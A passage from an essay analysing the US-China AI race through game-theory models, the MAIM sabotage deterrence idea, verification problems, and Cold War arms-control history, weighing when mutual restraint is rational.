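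An open race is also unlikely to last thirty years. If it ended after five years with a safe superintelligence, the total risk of catastrophe would have been 23 per cent, compared with 60 per cent under a balance that lasted thirty years. Slowing the race is useful mainly if people use the extra time to make AI safer or to reach an agreement that lowers both risks.

### When restraint is worth choosing

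The danger of an open race depends partly on how recklessly each country behaves. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risk. In the model, one of them is certain to build it first.

The first country to build AGI gets A, and the other gets B, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. When only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x of coming first, where x is below one half. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance. The expected payoffs for one country are:

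| | The rival keeps to the baseline | The rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **The country keeps to the baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **The country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), because the country is more likely to come first, but also lowers it by c. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whether or not it accelerates too, so c doesn't affect its choice and accelerating is always better.

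For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the better chance of coming first is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, and the result depends on whether c is above or below 16.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 66 | 46 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |

At a cost of 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, each does better by accelerating, so both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. At a cost of 30, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. A country that expects its rival to hold back does best to hold back too, but mutual acceleration can also persist because neither wants to be the only one holding back.

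With these numbers, a country in the second situation should keep to the baseline only if it thinks the chance that its rival will accelerate is below about 47 per cent. If c were 100, that threshold would rise to 84 per cent. A greater shared danger makes restraint easier to choose, but restraint is still the worse choice if the rival is certain to accelerate.

*Nuclear fallacy*, an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls that trap a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. If any AGI launched this year had a 50 per cent chance of destroying everyone, a government that was sure its rival would launch would face that risk whether or not it launched first, so it might as well try to be the winner if everyone survived.

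### What drives the result

The model's result depends on how bad it would be to come second. Abraham and colleagues give the loser a positive payoff, but a government that expects subjugation would not. If B were −100 instead of 20, the better chance of coming first would be worth 0.2 × 200 = 40, and a cost of 30 would no longer be enough to make restraint worthwhile. A more powerful superintelligence makes both losing the race and an accident worse, so the same forecast can strengthen or weaken the case for restraint. The model treats these two harms as independent, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations.

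The two governments must also see the danger similarly. If Washington puts the shared harm at 30 and Beijing puts it at 10, Beijing will accelerate. Washington, expecting this, will accelerate too, even though it thinks the race is a terrible mistake. Convincing one government that advanced AI is dangerous may therefore achieve little unless the other is also convinced.

Some writers disagree about which game describes the real race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, accepts that building nuclear weapons was a prisoner's dilemma but denies that the AI race is one. It compares using those weapons under MAD to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best by catching a stag together but settle for hares if they expect the others to leave. The coordination game in the RAND study has the same structure. In a prisoner's dilemma, states need penalties to make restraint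 worthwhile, but in a stag hunt it may be enough to assure them that others will hold back.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for both countries. In the RAND model, restraint is rational only when the shared danger is large enough and each side expects the other to hold back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to create that expectation without trust.

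In Abraham and colleagues' model, neither country can sabotage the other, but the payoffs suggest how MAIM could help. If the threat of sabotage made accelerating less likely to succeed, x might rise from 0.3 to 0.45. The better chance of coming first would then be worth only 4, so even a loss of 10 would make restraint stable. Both countries could get 60 instead of 50. If the threats occasionally caused wars by mistake, they would be worthwhile as long as the expected harm from those wars was below 10.

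In Philip Root's RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. The paper's last version is more hopeful. It adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI, and these could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on keeping the technology from spreading.

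Shared danger can therefore support cooperation in both models. But in the adapted version of Abraham and colleagues' game, the threat of sabotage stops countries from accelerating and nobody has to carry it out, whereas in Root's basic game the players do carry out sabotage. MAIM's value depends on governments behaving like the players in the first game. The threat could work in that game, but this isn't evidence that governments would behave the same way.

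### When AGI looks close

If the countries choose only once, neither can punish the other for cheating. Abraham and colleagues also study a game with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries benefit from ordinary AI progress until it does. If one country accelerates, the other can respond by accelerating in every later round.

Suppose the shared cost is again 10, which made a single round a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that each round without AGI is worth 3 to each country if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate, and 4 to a country that accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, lasting restraint is worth 87, while cheating once and then racing is worth about 71. The threat of a race is therefore enough to deter both countries from cheating.

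If AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving each round, restraint is worth about 61 and cheating about 64, because the game will probably end before the rival can punish the cheating. At the slower rate, cheating would also be better than restraint if the rival never noticed, since accelerating alone until AGI arrived would be worth 102.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, examines cheating more closely. In their model, each state first decides how much to oversee its own AI industry. The two states then repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly, or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives.

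Sytsma and Moon find that a state cannot prove its compliance if it does not know what its own companies are doing. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that wants to reach AGI first will still cheat unless its rival can detect it. They therefore recommend licences, audits, incident reports and registers of computing power, even before any international agreement. They also suggest helping a rival pay for its oversight, because the state that finds transparency more burdensome limits how feasible restraint is.

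Like Abraham and colleagues, they find that the threat of later punishment weakens as AGI comes to seem imminent. At that point, only measures tied to what happens after AGI may still deter cheating. An agreement could, for example, give every complying state access to an AGI's benefits and deny them to any state that cheated. But a state that controlled a superintelligence might refuse to share them, which is the same commitment problem that made a rising power's promises hard to believe.

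This timing is awkward for Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect governments to take superintelligence more seriously as its implications become clear. The fear that would bring governments to negotiate may peak when an agreement is hardest to enforce by threatening to race. Sabotage could help because disabling the project of a country that cheated would hurt it sooner than racing would. A threat of sabotage might therefore be more useful as the last resort in an agreement than as a substitute for one, provided inspectors caught the cheating before the country's AI could block the sabotage.

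### How long is the bridge?

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a transition to a regime that states can verify. They think states would prefer some visibility into and leverage over each other's projects to an all-out race that both sides treated as a national emergency. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is also fairly hopeful that a sabotage regime could become more stable, because states can learn more about each other's projects and become better able to disrupt them.

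Whether relying on a fragile balance is a good plan depends on how quickly a verified agreement replaces it. Suppose the balance carries a 2 per cent chance of war each year and, if there is no war, a 10 per cent chance of an agreement. War would come first about 17 per cent of the time. That would fall to about 9 per cent if the yearly chance of agreement were 20 per cent, and rise to about 29 per cent if it were 5 per cent.

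Threats may affect both the risk of war and the chance of agreement. If they doubled the yearly risk of war from 1 to 2 per cent and the yearly chance of agreement from 5 to 10 per cent, war would still come first about 17 per cent of the time. But agreement would come sooner, leaving less time for an AI catastrophe. If threats doubled the risk of war without making agreement more likely, they would clearly make things worse.

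Mazarr expects something like the last case. A ChatGPT summary that he endorses warns that strategies based on coercion may encourage "secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability". A developer that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its data centres and distrust foreign inspectors, whose reports could help an attacker choose targets. Yet the two countries would need inspectors to move beyond the fragile balance. As of June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between them.

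### From exposed bombers to the agreements of 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union made a transition of this kind. The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, when American bombers were still exposed to surprise attack. In May 1972 the two countries signed the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement that froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. The transition took almost fifteen years. If the risk of war had been 2 per cent a year, the total risk over that time would have been about 26 per cent.

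The real risk may have been higher. In October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland reported a missile attack after picking up the rising moon. Two years later, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire it and another officer talked him out of it. President Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even.

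Fear helped to produce agreements. Within ten months of the Cuban crisis, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that rivals who threaten each other can still cooperate. But getting a hotline would not justify deliberately repeating the crisis, and both countries' survival does not show that they were likely to survive.

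Besides fear, the agreements depended on survivable missiles and a way to check compliance. By 1972 both countries had missiles that could survive a first strike, so neither had to worry that limits would leave it helpless. Each could also count the other's missile silos from space without asking permission. Inspections on the ground had been much harder to agree on, because Soviet leaders regarded them as a cover for spying. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without on-site inspection.

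Countries would have to make the same transition in AI with fewer of these advantages, because satellites cannot show what a data centre's chips are doing. Inspections that could show this would be more like those the Soviet Union refused than those it accepted. Both countries' existing nuclear deterrents partly substitute for secure AI projects, at least while both expect those deterrents to survive.

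The Cold War also supports the claim that threatening behaviour can block agreement. On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later. MAIM begins with espionage and covert sabotage, so the discovery of foreign hackers in a laboratory could similarly disrupt talks about AI. The superpowers did eventually reach their first major nuclear agreements, but only after the Cuban missile crisis.

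The agreements of 1972 did not end the danger either, and Petrov's false alarm came eleven years later. The agreements did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries kept adding more, which gave an attacker a better chance of destroying several enemy missiles with one of its own.

Dodge and Hochberg's NIPP analysis is right that the Soviet Union cheated on arms control. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Washington could spend six years arguing about it because one radar did not give the Soviet Union a working missile defence. A government that caught its rival running an intelligence recursion might have only a few months to respond.
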